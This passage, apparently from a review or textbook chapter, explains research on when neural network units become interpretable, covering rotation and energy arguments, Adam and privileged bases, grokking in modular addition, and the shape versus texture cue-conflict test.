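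| Label | Average (snow, trees) | Readout weights | Rotated readout weights | Score for $z=(0,1)$ | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter wood | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) | (0, −1.41) | −1 | 0.33 |
| Ski slope | (2, 0.5) | (−0.5, −2) | (1.06, −1.77) | −2 | 0.12 |
| Forest | (0.5, 2) | (−2, −0.5) | (−1.06, −1.77) | −0.5 | 0.55 |

One network that minimises the loss has $h(z)=z$, with a snow unit and a tree unit. Now rotate its activity by 45 degrees and rotate the readout to match:

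$$h'(z)=Qz,\qquad U'=UQ^\top,\qquad Q=\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Since $Q^\top Q$ is the identity, $U'h'(z)=Uz$ for every image, so the probabilities and the loss are unchanged. For example, an image with trees and no snow, $z=(0,1)$, now has activity $(-0.71,\,0.71)$. Its score for "forest" is $(-1.06)(-0.71)+(-1.77)(0.71)=0.75-1.25=-0.5$, as before. But the first unit now measures snow minus trees and the second measures snow plus trees, so neither measures trees alone.

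Whether a representation separates factors matters to anyone who wants to change only one of them. *DSReg* (2026) gives the example of a representation that mixes an object's position with the lighting. It predicts the scene as well as one that separates the two, but a controller that can change only one variable in the representation can't move the object without also changing the light.

### Non-negative activity and energy

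Units with a ReLU, the nonlinearity AlexNet uses, can't produce the activity $(-0.71,\,0.71)$ because a ReLU sets negative values to zero. Rotating the other way also produces a negative coordinate, this time for a picture with only snow. When the factors can take any non-negative value, every rotation of these two units gives some pictures a negative coordinate.

Non-negativity still allows other mixtures. The activities $h_1=z_1+0.5z_2$ and $h_2=0.5z_1+z_2$ are never negative, and a suitable readout can undo the mixing without changing the loss. To exclude such cases, Zhou and Klindt add a preference for low *energy*, the average sum of squared activities. They also fix the average variance of the activity within each label. Otherwise, a network could lower its energy indefinitely by shrinking its activities and enlarging its readout weights.

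In the snow-and-trees example, the unmixed network has an energy of 7, while the non-negative mixture, scaled to the same within-label variance, has an energy of 8.6. The difference comes from cross terms. Squaring a sum such as $z_1+0.5z_2$ adds a multiple of $z_1z_2$, which is never negative here. Only a network with one factor per unit avoids all of these terms.

Low energy favours unmixed features only under the non-negativity condition. The rotated network has the same energy as the unmixed one because rotation preserves lengths. If negative signs are allowed, the mixture $h_1=z_1-0.5z_2$, $h_2=z_2-0.5z_1$ has an energy of 5.4 after the same scaling, so low energy would favour mixing.

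In the general theorem, the lowest-energy network among those that minimise the loss has exactly one factor per unit, although the order and positive scale of the units can vary. The theorem requires the layer to have the same number of units as factors. It also requires equally common labels, and factors that follow exponential distributions like those in the example, with the same product of averages for each label.

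The theorem also assumes that labels come before factors, as when someone thinks of a digit and then draws it. Zhou and Klindt describe ordinary image labelling as the opposite case, in which an observer labels an existing picture. Their one-factor-per-unit result doesn't cover that case.

The test used artificial data with five factors and 100 classes. Each network's score was the average correlation between a factor and its best-matching unit, where a score of 1 means one factor per unit. The table shows how weight decay affected ten ReLU networks after a million updates.

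| Weight decay | Networks that reached 0.90 | Median final score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 of 10 | 0.878 |
| 0.003 | 7 of 10 | 0.946 |
| 0.01 | 9 of 10 | 0.993 |
| 0.03 | 10 of 10 | 0.987 |

Without an added penalty, training moved units towards encoding one factor each but usually did not fully achieve this. Linear recovery of the factors remained near perfect without the penalty.

Some changes to the data lowered the score more than removing the penalty did. With weight decay at 0.03, randomly flipping the signs of 10% of the factor values lowered the score from 0.994 to 0.770, and flipping half of them lowered it to 0.049. Replacing the exponential distributions with log-normal ones gave a score of 0.668, while using gamma or Weibull distributions barely changed it.

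The theorem doesn't explain why a network with the same weight decay but no ReLU on its output layer still scored 0.968. Weight decay can't be responsible on its own, because rotating the layer and its readout leaves both the loss and the sum of squared weights unchanged. But Zhou and Klindt trained with Adam, which scales the step for each weight separately, so its updates do depend on the rotation. Adam without weight decay did not align the units of such networks, so the alignment may come from combining the two. Repeating the runs with plain gradient descent would test this.

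### Axes that come from the optimiser

Language models provide more direct evidence about Adam. A transformer carries information between layers in a vector called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to through linear maps. Rotating this vector and adjusting the maps to match would leave the network's function unchanged, so the vector's individual coordinates should have no special role. If a particular set of axes does stand out, researchers call it a *privileged basis*.

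Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, found a privileged basis in a model with 200 million parameters. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates sometimes took extreme values. As a more general test, they measured kurtosis, which rises when a few extreme values dominate. Activity that favours no axes should have a kurtosis of 3. The model's kurtosis was far higher, but it fell to almost exactly 3 when they measured the same activity in randomly rotated coordinates.

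Elhage and colleagues then looked for the cause of the extreme values. Layer normalisation, which rescales the stream, treats the coordinates slightly differently from other directions, but the extreme values persisted after they replaced it with a version that does not. Rounding errors were another possible cause, but rotating a trained model barely changed its loss. Finally, they trained a model with a fixed random rotation between the stream and the computations inside the layers, and it performed as well as the original. The extreme values appeared along the axes in which the layers compute, while the stream's coordinates had a kurtosis of about 3. This left Adam as the main remaining candidate, but they did not train a model with another optimiser.

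Caples and Neuhaus, in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, ran that experiment with a 12-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. The model's excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam but stayed near zero with stochastic gradient descent and momentum. Both runs reached the same loss, though Adam needed only about one sixteenth as many steps. In this model, whether the axes stood out depended on the optimiser, not on how low the loss got.

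People can't necessarily interpret a coordinate with extreme values, so extreme values do not show that Adam produces object detectors. Stochastic gradient descent has no preference for particular axes, so in a classifier trained with it, the ReLU is a likelier reason than the optimizer that Bau and colleagues lost most of their unique detectors when they rotated a layer.

The evidence is mixed on whether separately trained networks end up with the same axes. McCann (2026) reports in *Polymorphism Is Rotation* that independently trained transformers compute the same function in residual streams that differ by an essentially random rotation. This fits linear recovery but is harder to reconcile with a strong preference for axes, which should give two networks similar units in a different order. However, Adam's effect may be limited to a few extreme coordinates.

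Zhou and Klindt looked at single units instead. If single units recover real factors, the interpretable units of one network should have close counterparts in another. They measured interpretability with Zimmermann and colleagues' automatic score, and found that more interpretable units tended to have closer counterparts in all twelve comparisons among four vision networks and, more weakly, in three language models. The correlations were positive but not statistically significant in recordings from two macaques. However, the interpretability score may favour simple features such as a plain colour, and most networks probably have units for these whether or not colour is one of the factors behind the labels.

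### Why sparse autoencoders can recover factors

Images can contain far more kinds of things than a layer has units. Zhou and Klindt therefore also consider labels that depend on the factors only through a smaller number of combinations, $A^*z$. A wide enough network recovers these combinations linearly, but many different sets of factors can produce the same combinations. Sparsity, meaning that only a few factors are present in any one image, can remove this ambiguity.

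Suppose two units represent three factors. Snow alone gives activity in the direction $(1,0)$, trees alone in the direction $(0,1)$, and water alone in the direction $(0.71,\,0.71)$. An activity of $(0.71,\,0.71)$ could come from water at strength 1, or from snow and trees each at strength 0.71. If no picture contains more than one of the three, the activity must come from water.

In the general case, Zhou and Klindt assume that at most $k$ factors are non-zero in each image, and that no two different sets of factor values this sparse give the same $A^*z$. They prove that the learned matrix $A$ then discards exactly the same information as $A^*$, so the sparsest explanation of the network's activity is the correct one. Sparse autoencoders are trained to find sparse explanations. Unlike the theorem on single units, this result applies when the image comes before the label.

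The experiment compressed 16 factors into 8 dimensions. A linear decoder recovered about half of the variance in the factors, as expected from 8 dimensions out of 16. A sparse method given the matrix $A$ recovered almost all of it. But a sparse autoencoder also has to learn its dictionary of directions. When the sparse method had to do this too, its average correlation with the true factors was about 0.86 with one factor active at a time, and notably lower with two or three. The theorem guarantees that the factors can be recovered once $A$ is known, which is an easier problem than the one interpretability researchers face.

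Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, tested whether a real network combines concepts by addition, as linear recovery implies. When they added a vision transformer's activity for a picture of an elephant to its activity for a picture of a pink ball, the sum resembled its activity for a picture of both. Across ten more examples, the resemblance was significantly above baseline for the network's activity, but not for raw pixels. They also cite earlier work in which a sparse, non-negative method for representing words raised people's success on an interpretability test from 46% to 92%.

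### Next-word prediction

Language models also minimise cross-entropy, with the words or word fragments of a vocabulary as the labels. In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) model text as the product of hidden concepts and show that the loss and the implicit bias of gradient descent together promote linear representations of those concepts. They found linear representations after training on data that matched their model, and confirmed some of the theory's predictions in LLaMA-2, a large language model. In their account, the optimiser contributes even to linearity, whereas the image theorems leave out its role by assuming that training has reached a global minimum.

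Other results limit which quantities are encoded linearly. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) proves, for its own model of text, that activity linearly encodes the logarithms of the concepts' probabilities given the context. One condition is that the context leaves almost no doubt about which concepts are present. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) notes that even when a model predicts the next word fragment perfectly, its activity can still vary freely in the directions that its output matrix removes. These directions play the same role as $\nu(z)$ in a classifier.

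### What the assumptions contribute

The image theorems assume that the logarithms of the label probabilities are linear in the factors, up to a shared constant, and much of the conclusion follows from that assumption. If the labels in the snow-and-trees example depended on the square of the amount of trees, the same proof would show that the network represents the square linearly and the amount itself nonlinearly. The "true" factors in these theorems are whichever quantities make the label probabilities take the softmax form, whether or not people have names for them.

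Klindt and colleagues acknowledge that it is controversial to assume that data have a true generating process. They argue that the theory also works if factors are properties that one can extract from an image. This version does not require a true generating process, but the extracted properties must still relate to the labels in the right way.

Trained networks also differ from the networks at the global minimum that the theorems describe. With unlimited data and uncertain labels, the loss is at its minimum when the network matches the true label probabilities. On a finite training set that a network can classify perfectly, unregularised cross-entropy has no minimum, as in Soudry and colleagues' theorem. A low training loss doesn't show that the network's probabilities are right, since Zhang and colleagues' networks also fitted random labels.

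Finally, the equations constrain the network only for combinations of factors that occur in the data, and these combinations have to vary in every direction. In the earlier example with two training pictures, all the data lay on one line, so the loss did not determine the relative weight of outline and surface. If the cues varied independently and the labels followed the softmax form, the best predictor would have to weight each cue as the label probabilities do. Few ordinary photographs show knives with elephant skin, so a network's prediction for such a picture depends on how it extrapolates, which these theorems do not cover.

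## Modular addition with and without weight decay

The scene-network experiments left open whether readable units depend on weight decay. Several groups have tested this on addition modulo a prime $p$, a much simpler task for which researchers know in detail what the trained network computes.

Adding modulo $p$ means adding two whole numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by $p$, as on a clock with $p$ hours. Modulo 7, for example, 5 + 4 = 2. The network receives each number as a list of $p$ digits, all 0 except for a 1 in that number's position, so nothing in the input shows that 5 comes after 4. It chooses one of $p$ answers. There are only $p^2$ possible pairs, and researchers train the network on some of them and test it on the rest. The network can get every training pair right by memorising the answers, but that doesn't help with the test pairs.

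### Addition as rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a one-layer transformer adds modulo 113. The network places each number on a circle. For a frequency $k$, the number $a$ sits at the angle $wa$, where $w=2\pi k/p$, and the network represents it by $\cos(wa)$ and $\sin(wa)$. Later layers combine the two numbers using trigonometric identities:

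$$\cos(w(a+b))=\cos(wa)\cos(wb)-\sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$
$$\sin(w(a+b))=\sin(wa)\cos(wb)+\cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

A third identity gives each candidate answer $c$ a score:

$$\cos(w(a+b-c))=\cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc)+\sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc)$$

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the correct remainder, because whole turns around the circle don't change a cosine.

Take 5 + 4 modulo 7 with $k=1$, so that each step around the circle is 51.4 degrees. The number 5 has cosine −0.223 and sine −0.975, and 4 has −0.901 and −0.434. The first identity gives 0.201 − 0.423, or about −0.22, and the second gives 0.878 + 0.097, or about 0.97. That is the position of the number 2 on the circle. The scores are:

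| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

One frequency is enough to identify the correct answer here, but with 113 numbers on the circle, the closest wrong answers score much nearer to the correct one. Frequency 14 gives a score of 0.998 to an answer that is off by 8. Frequency 35 gives that answer a score of −0.990, so adding the two scores rules it out. The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed used five frequencies.

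The network's individual units are interpretable too. For 433 of the 512 hidden units, a simple formula with one frequency explained more than 85% of the unit's activity. Deleting the five frequencies from the network's scores reduced its performance to chance, while deleting everything else lowered the loss by 70%. Four other networks with different random starts learned the same algorithm with other frequencies. These results are much stronger evidence of interpretability than a unit's overlap with labelled lamps, because they account for nearly everything the network does.

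### Grokking under weight decay

Nanda and colleagues trained on 30% of the pairs, using cross-entropy and AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay as a separate step. With their settings, this step shrank every weight by 0.1% per update. Training accuracy soon reached 100%, but accuracy on the held-out pairs stayed low until about epoch 10,000 and then rose to nearly 100%. Power and colleagues first reported this kind of delayed jump in 2022 and called it *grokking*.

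To see what happened during the delay, Nanda and colleagues deleted the five final frequencies from the network's scores at various points in training and measured the loss on the training pairs. For the first 1,400 epochs this loss fell along with the ordinary training loss, so the network was fitting the pairs without those frequencies. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400 the loss with the frequencies deleted rose, although the ordinary training and test losses barely moved. The sum of squared weights fell over the same period. Then it fell sharply, the remains of the memorised solution disappeared, and test loss dropped. Most of the algorithm was therefore in place before test accuracy improved.

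A common explanation, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) credits to Varma and co-workers, is that the weight needed to produce the same scores grows with the number of training pairs if the network memorises them, but stays the same if it learns the general rule. With enough pairs, weight decay therefore favours the rule. Experiments confirmed the explanation's prediction of "ungrokking", in which a network that has learned the rule goes back to memorising when training continues on too few pairs.

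When Nanda and colleagues removed weight decay, the network never generalised. Deleting the key frequencies never began to hurt its performance, which suggests that the algorithm did not form. With dropout instead of weight decay, the network grokked in all three runs at each of two dropout rates, but with a penalty on the sum of absolute weights it never did. So in this set-up, some regularisers caused the interpretable features to appear.

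### Whether the features need a regulariser

Weight decay isn't necessary in every set-up. In *Grokking modular arithmetic*, Gromov (2023) trained a network with one hidden layer, whose units square their input, on about half the pairs. He used plain gradient descent with no regulariser, and a squared loss, which penalises the squared distance between the network's scores and the correct output. The network still grokked, and its weights became periodic.

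Gromov also wrote down weights that solve the task exactly in the limit of a wide network. Each hidden unit adds a cosine of $a$ to a cosine of $b$ and squares the result. The square contains the term in $\cos(w(a+b))$ needed for the task and several unwanted terms. If the phase of each unit's output weights equals the sum of its two input phases, the useful terms from different units add up, while the unwanted ones have scattered phases and largely cancel. The trained networks approximately satisfied this condition. Their weights grew at the onset of grokking, so shrinking weights can't have produced the features.

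The two studies differ in loss, architecture, optimiser and share of pairs used for training. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) give a reason why cross-entropy in particular seems to need weight decay. Without weight decay, the scores keep growing after the model gets every training pair right, as in Soudry and colleagues' theorem, and eventually the computer's arithmetic is too imprecise to calculate the loss correctly. A wrong answer that scores 17 points below the correct one adds only $e^{-17}$, about 0.00000004, to a sum that is otherwise 1. Standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds this sum back to 1, so the loss on that pair becomes exactly zero and the correct answer's score no longer produces a gradient.

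They tested this explanation in several ways, all without weight decay. Computing the softmax in 64-bit arithmetic delayed the failure and let test accuracy rise further when there were enough training pairs. When they replaced the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows linearly, which they call StableMax, networks generalised in settings where they had stayed at chance with ordinary cross-entropy, and the weights grew substantially as this happened. A third change kept the loss the same but removed the part of each update that points along the current weights, which usually only scales up the scores. Networks trained this way generalised with almost no delay.

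So a penalty isn't necessary, but these experiments don't show that cross-entropy is enough without one. StableMax changes the objective by replacing the exponential tail that the maximum-margin theorem depends on. The modified optimiser keeps the objective but blocks the same growth that weight decay opposes. Squared loss doesn't keep falling as the outputs are scaled up, which fits Gromov's result. Yet Prieto and colleagues found that networks with more than one hidden layer didn't generalise under squared loss without a regulariser, and their explanation for cross-entropy doesn't account for that failure.

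Recent work on shallow networks still gives weight decay a large role. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) describes it as a threshold that determines whether the periodic structure forms in two-layer networks. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) reports 7,560 runs modulo 23 with squared loss, over a grid of learning rates and weight decay strengths. In its examples, a network with weight decay of 0.00003 memorised, one with 0.0001 generalised, and one with 0.001 fitted the training pairs but later stopped fitting them. The learning rate also differed between these examples. The weakest decay in the grid was 0.000005, so no run tested Gromov's condition of no weight decay.

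### Why a large margin favours single frequencies

Networks keep learning cosines for modular addition even though many other weights also solve it, which needs an explanation. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) prove in *Feature emergence via margin maximization* that, in one kind of network, only weights that use cosines reach the maximum margin. The margin is the gap between the correct answer's score and the highest score among the wrong answers, measured on the input pair where this gap is smallest, with the total size of the weights held fixed.

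The theorem covers networks with one hidden layer of at least $4(p-1)$ units, no bias terms and the same squaring function that Gromov used. A unit with weights $u$ for the first number, $v$ for the second and $w$ for the answer adds $(u_a+v_b)^2w_c$ to the score of answer $c$. The data must include all $p^2$ pairs. The theorem measures the size of the weights by the $L_{2,3}$ norm,

$$\|\theta\|_{2,3}=\Big(\sum_i\|\omega_i\|_2^3\Big)^{1/3}$$

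where $\omega_i$ lists all the weights of unit $i$ and $\|\omega_i\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of their squares.

Averaged over all pairs and all wrong answers, one unit's contribution to the gap is

$$\frac{2}{(p-1)p^2}\sum_{j\neq0}\hat u(j)\,\hat v(j)\,\hat w(-j)$$

where $\hat u(j)$ is the strength and phase of frequency $j$ in the weights $u$. Each term multiplies three strengths, but the limit on the unit's size applies to the sum of their squares. If a unit splits its weights equally between two frequencies, each strength falls by a factor of 1.41 and each product by a factor of 2.83. The two products together then come to only 71% of what a single frequency would give.

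Doubling all of a unit's weights multiplies its output by eight and, because the norm uses an exponent of 3, also multiplies its term in the norm by eight. The network can therefore spread a fixed total of these terms over many units without losing output, which lets it include every frequency and lower the scores of all the wrong answers. Morwani and colleagues conclude that in any maximum-margin network of this kind, each active unit has exactly one frequency and every frequency appears in at least one unit. They also construct weights that fit every pair without this sparsity, but with a smaller margin.

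In their experiments, networks trained with a small $L_{2,3}$ penalty matched the theorem. In a ReLU network trained with an ordinary penalty on squared weights, a unit's strongest frequency typically held about 90% of its total power, so the units were nearly but not exactly single-frequency.

The theorem applies to the minimum of cross-entropy plus an $L_{2,3}$ penalty, as that penalty shrinks towards zero. This is still explicit regularisation, and few people train with this norm. Gradient descent without a penalty also tends to increase the margin in networks of this type, but relative to the $L_2$ norm of the weights, which the theorem doesn't cover. *Why Do You Grok?* (2024) also uses an explicit penalty in place of an implicit bias. It imitates Adam by running gradient descent with a tiny penalty on the largest weight.

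Margins can't be the whole explanation, because Gromov's networks learned the same features under squared loss. Squared loss penalises scores that overshoot their targets, so it doesn't keep increasing the margin.

### When the features form

The long delay before generalisation in grokking depends on the training set-up. With weight decay unchanged, Nanda and colleagues saw no delay when they trained on 60% or more of the pairs, and no generalisation within 40,000 epochs when they trained on 10% or 20%. With a modulus of 401, training on 30% of the pairs was enough for the network to generalise immediately. With a modulus of 53, the network trained on 30% generalised only when they raised weight decay from 1 to 5.

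Weaker weight decay lengthens the delay. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) cites an earlier result that networks with large initial weights of scale $\alpha$ and a small weight decay $\lambda$ take a time of order $\lambda^{-1}\log\alpha$ to switch to a maximum-margin solution. Halving the weight decay therefore doubles the delay, while doubling the initial weights only adds a fixed amount to it.

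The delay in generalisation can also disappear without a regulariser. Prieto and colleagues replaced the usual one-hot encoding of each number with a random 14-bit string, which makes the pairs harder to memorise. Training and test accuracy then rose together.

Because timing varies so much, a network that hasn't generalised by the end of a run may just need more training. Gromov makes this point about gradient descent with few training pairs. This explanation is less likely for networks trained with cross-entropy and no weight decay, because rounding errors can stop them learning altogether.

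### Removing the memorised part

In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) favour the view that weight decay in two-layer networks mainly clears away everything except the periodic features, rather than creating them. They trained a network with 512 ReLU units to add modulo 23, using 75% of the pairs and a weight decay of 2. While the network memorised these pairs, all the frequencies in a unit grew, but at different speeds. They explain this by analysing training from small random weights, where the frequency that starts out strongest, with its input and output phases best aligned, grows fastest. A network that has only memorised its training pairs thus already contains what they call a "perturbed Fourier solution". Weight decay then removes the weaker frequencies from each unit, and test loss falls.

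This is hard to reconcile with the run in which Nanda et al. used no weight decay and saw no sign of the algorithm. He et al. used a much larger share of the pairs and a different architecture, and either might explain the difference. Switching off weight decay in their network at the end of memorisation would show how much of the final structure the loss can produce by itself.

Prieto and colleagues looked at the output weights of a network that had generalised with StableMax and no weight decay. A few frequencies dominated those weights too, which suggests that a separate clean-up by weight decay isn't essential. They call these results "very superficial" and didn't repeat the full analysis of the algorithm.

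The weights were also easier to read with some regularisers than with others. Nanda and colleagues measured how unevenly the weights that encode the input numbers spread over the frequencies, on a scale where 0 means evenly and values near 1 mean that a few frequencies dominate. One-layer networks trained modulo 113 with weight decay scored between 0.62 and 0.80. Those trained with dropout scored between 0.19 and 0.26, although they got at least 99.6% of test pairs right. They may not have trained for long enough, or dropout may force a network to keep redundant copies. Either way, the dropout networks generalised almost perfectly with weights that were harder to read than those of the original network.

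### From exact symmetry to photographs

Modular addition has an exact symmetry that photographs lack. Adding 1 to either input moves the answer one step around the circle, whatever the other input is. Sines and cosines are the natural functions for describing such shifts, and the proof by Morwani and colleagues uses this symmetry to treat all pairs of inputs alike. No comparable rule relates all pictures of bedrooms to one another, so the proof does not imply that bed detectors maximise a margin.

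Modular addition also has one correct answer for every input, so a network that learns the rule gives the same answers whether or not its weights are periodic. In an image, by contrast, shape and texture can suggest different labels. Modular addition can therefore provide evidence about interpretable units, but little about texture bias.

This result is a counterexample to the claim that readable units always need a penalty. It doesn't show how often they would appear without one in image classifiers, where numerical failure may not be the obstacle. Prieto and colleagues tried their two methods on ImageNet with a ResNet-18, keeping the usual weight decay in the baseline. Accuracy was 69.3% with ordinary training, 65.9% with StableMax and 69.0% with the modified optimiser.

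A regularizer's effect on interpretability may even change direction from one network to another. Dropout was associated with more object detectors in Zhou and colleagues' scene network, but replacing weight decay with dropout in the addition networks was associated with weights that were harder to interpret.

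## The cue-conflict test and its re-measurement

Ordinary photographs rarely show whether a network classifies images by shape or by texture, because an elephant's outline nearly always comes with elephant skin. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues therefore made pictures whose shape and texture belong to different classes, and showed them to people and networks.

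The experiments also included pictures with no texture. Networks recognised black silhouettes much less often than people did, and the gap was wider for line drawings. But these networks had trained on photographs and had never seen a line drawing, so the errors might come from the unfamiliar style rather than an inability to use shape. Pictures with conflicting cues look more like photographs, which reduces this problem.

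### Making pictures with two answers

*Style transfer* combines the content of one image with the style of another, using a trained convolutional network to measure both. It adjusts the pixels of a new picture by gradient descent until two conditions roughly hold. Units in a deep layer must respond at each position much as they do to the object photograph. And for each pair of units $i$ and $j$ in a layer, the new picture must match the texture photograph on the sum

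$$G_{ij}=\sum_p a_i(p)\,a_j(p)$$

where $a_i(p)$ is the activity of unit $i$ at position $p$. The sum records which features occur together, such as wrinkles and grey, but not where they occur. Nothing in it confines the texture to the object, so elephant skin also fills the background behind the cat.

Geirhos and colleagues used 16 classes: five animals (bear, bird, cat, dog and elephant), five vehicles (aeroplane, bicycle, boat, car and truck) and six household objects (bottle, chair, clock, keyboard, knife and oven). For each class, they collected ten photographs of objects on a white background and three photographs of textures. The animal textures were usually skin or fur, and the textures for manufactured things were often many of the same object side by side, such as bottles. They kept only photographs that all four of their networks classified correctly, because a texture that a network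 can't recognise would be no use in a cue-conflict image.

The 160 objects and 48 textures allow 7,680 combinations. The researchers made five pictures for each pairing of a shape class with a texture class, for a total of 1,280 (16 × 16 × 5). In 80 of these, the two classes are the same (a bicycle with bicycle texture), so there is no conflict. People saw all 1,280 pictures, but the analysis excludes those 80, leaving 1,200.

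Ten people did this part of the study. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by 200 milliseconds of visual noise. The noise was meant to limit further processing in the brain, since the networks process each picture in a single pass. People then had 1.5 seconds to click one of 16 icons. The instructions favoured neither cue and said there was no right or wrong answer. For the networks, the researchers mapped the 1,000 ImageNet labels onto the same 16 classes.

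Among answers that matched one of the two cues, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. AlexNet chose it 42.9% of the time, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%. A ResNet-101 trained on Open Images, another large collection of photographs, also favoured texture, so the effect isn't specific to ImageNet. Another ten people still leaned substantially towards shape when told to ignore it and answer by texture.

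### What the ratio leaves out

These percentages are values of *shape bias*. If a network names the shape class on $n_s$ pictures and the texture class on $n_t$, then

$$\text{shape bias}=\frac{n_s}{n_s+n_t}$$

Shape bias and texture bias are calculated only from pictures on which the network predicts either the shape class or the texture class. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) repeats the test on a ResNet-50 and reports that the network predicted one of these two classes on 65.8% of the pictures, with a shape bias of 21.4%. Although its texture bias was therefore 78.6%, the network predicted the texture class on only 51.7% of all pictures. It predicted the shape class on 14.1% (0.214 × 65.8%) and some third class on the remaining 34.2%.

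The same study changed the pictures but not the network. The table gives its results, with the shares of all pictures calculated the same way.

| Change to the pictures | Shape bias (%) | Answered by shape (%) | Answered by texture (%) | Neither (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.4 | 14.1 | 51.7 | 34.2 |
| Background masked | 66.3 | 44.0 | 22.3 | 33.7 |
| Masked and shrunk to 50% | 87.7 | 50.1 | 7.0 | 42.9 |
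| Masked and shrunk to 25% | 89.1 | 38.0 | 4.7 | 57.3 |

Masking the background turns a network with a strong texture bias into one with a shape bias without changing its weights. The last two rows show a flaw in the ratio. Shape bias rises slightly between them even though the share of shape answers falls by 12 points, because texture answers fall by a larger proportion.

In *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022) removed the background texture gradually. They tested whether a network's response to one picture was closer to its response to another of the same shape or to another of the same texture. An ordinary ResNet-50 favoured texture until the background texture was completely gone, and then favoured shape slightly. This effect is smaller than the masking result but in the same direction.

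An untrained ResNet-50 also showed a fairly strong shape bias in that study. The original formula has a similar weakness, since a network that guessed at random among the 16 classes would score 50%. A high shape bias on its own is therefore poor evidence that a network has learned about shapes.

### Training on painted photographs

Geirhos and colleagues then tested whether different training images would change the result. They made Stylized-ImageNet by giving every ImageNet photograph the style of a painting picked at random from a collection of 79,434, so a lemur might have the brushwork of a seascape. The texture no longer predicts the label, but the overall outline tends to survive. They used a different style-transfer method from the one used for the test pictures, so that a network couldn't do well on the test just by adapting to one method.

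A ResNet-50 trained on these images had a shape bias of 81%, compared with 22% after ordinary training. The architecture and the classification task were the same. The loss and the architecture therefore don't determine the texture bias by themselves, and in this sense it doesn't come from the training objective alone.

Outlines and texture both predict ImageNet's labels, so the dataset doesn't force a network to use texture, and something else in training must favour one of them. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that texture is a shortcut. If it is enough to get the labels right, training puts little pressure on a network to learn much else. This is a claim about implicit bias, meaning which solution training reaches, and their experiment doesn't test it directly.

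They also trained a network on ordinary and stylised images together, then on ordinary ImageNet alone. Its final ImageNet accuracy was 76.7%, slightly above the 76.1% of a standard ResNet-50. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that its shape bias was 36.6% after the joint training but fell to 22.9% after the return to ordinary photographs, almost the same as the 22.2% the paper reports for a network that had never seen a stylised image. Ordinary ImageNet training seems to move a network back towards texture answers even when it starts with a higher shape bias.

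### How far small patches go

Geirhos and colleagues had reason to think that texture might be enough for ImageNet. In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) had modified a ResNet-50 so that each unit in its last convolutional layer received input from only a small square of the image. This network, called a BagNet, classifies an image by the local features it contains, regardless of their arrangement. With squares of 33 × 33 pixels, about 2% of the area of a standard 224 × 224 image, its top five predictions included the correct label for 87.6% of ImageNet images. With squares of 17 × 17 pixels, it matched AlexNet's accuracy.

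Geirhos and colleagues also trained and tested BagNets on their stylised images. The table gives each network's top-five accuracy on the kind of images it was trained on.

| Network | Largest region a unit can see | ImageNet (%) | Stylized-ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | No added limit | 92.9 | 79.0 |
| BagNet-33 | 33 × 33 pixels | 86.4 | 48.9 |
| BagNet-17 | 17 × 17 pixels | 80.3 | 29.3 |
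| BagNet-9 | 9 × 9 pixels | 70.0 | 10.0 |

Shrinking the visible region to 9 pixels lowers accuracy by 23 percentage points on ordinary photographs and by 69 on stylised ones. Style transfer therefore removes most of the useful local information, and a network that does well on Stylized-ImageNet has to combine information from more distant parts of the image.

BagNets show that small patches are sufficient for most of ImageNet's labels, but not that an ordinary ResNet-50, which can see the whole image, works the same way. Farahat, Effenberger and Vinck (2023), in *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks*, tested whether networks use the arrangement of features when they can. They trained networks with a limited view, froze them, and fed their features into a second network that could combine features from the whole image. In one version the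 features stayed in place, and in another a fixed shuffle moved them. If arrangement carried no useful information, the second network should have done equally well in both.

They concluded that convolutional networks can use fairly long-range arrangements, but only up to an intermediate scale, short of the whole object. How much the networks do so depends on the data. When the first network had a small field of view, the second network added a lot of accuracy for hand-drawn sketches, which have no texture. It added relatively little for ImageNet and for photographs of animals. The strategy also varied between classes within ImageNet.

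### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object to the cue-conflict test on three grounds.

- **The textures contain more than texture.** They also carry colour and pieces of local shape, so an answer that matches the texture class may depend on either. This is plainly true of a "texture" made of many bottles.
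- **The texture covers the whole picture.** The shape occupies only part of it, so the texture class has the stronger signal. The masking experiment supports this objection.
- **The icons show silhouettes.** People clicked on small outlines of objects, which may have led them to answer by shape.

The objection about icons remains untested. Burgert and colleagues replaced the icons with a grid of class names, but their pictures contained no cue conflicts, so we can't tell from their study how people would have classified the original pictures without the icons. When Geirhos and colleagues told people to answer by texture, they still leaned towards shape, but they were choosing from the same icons.

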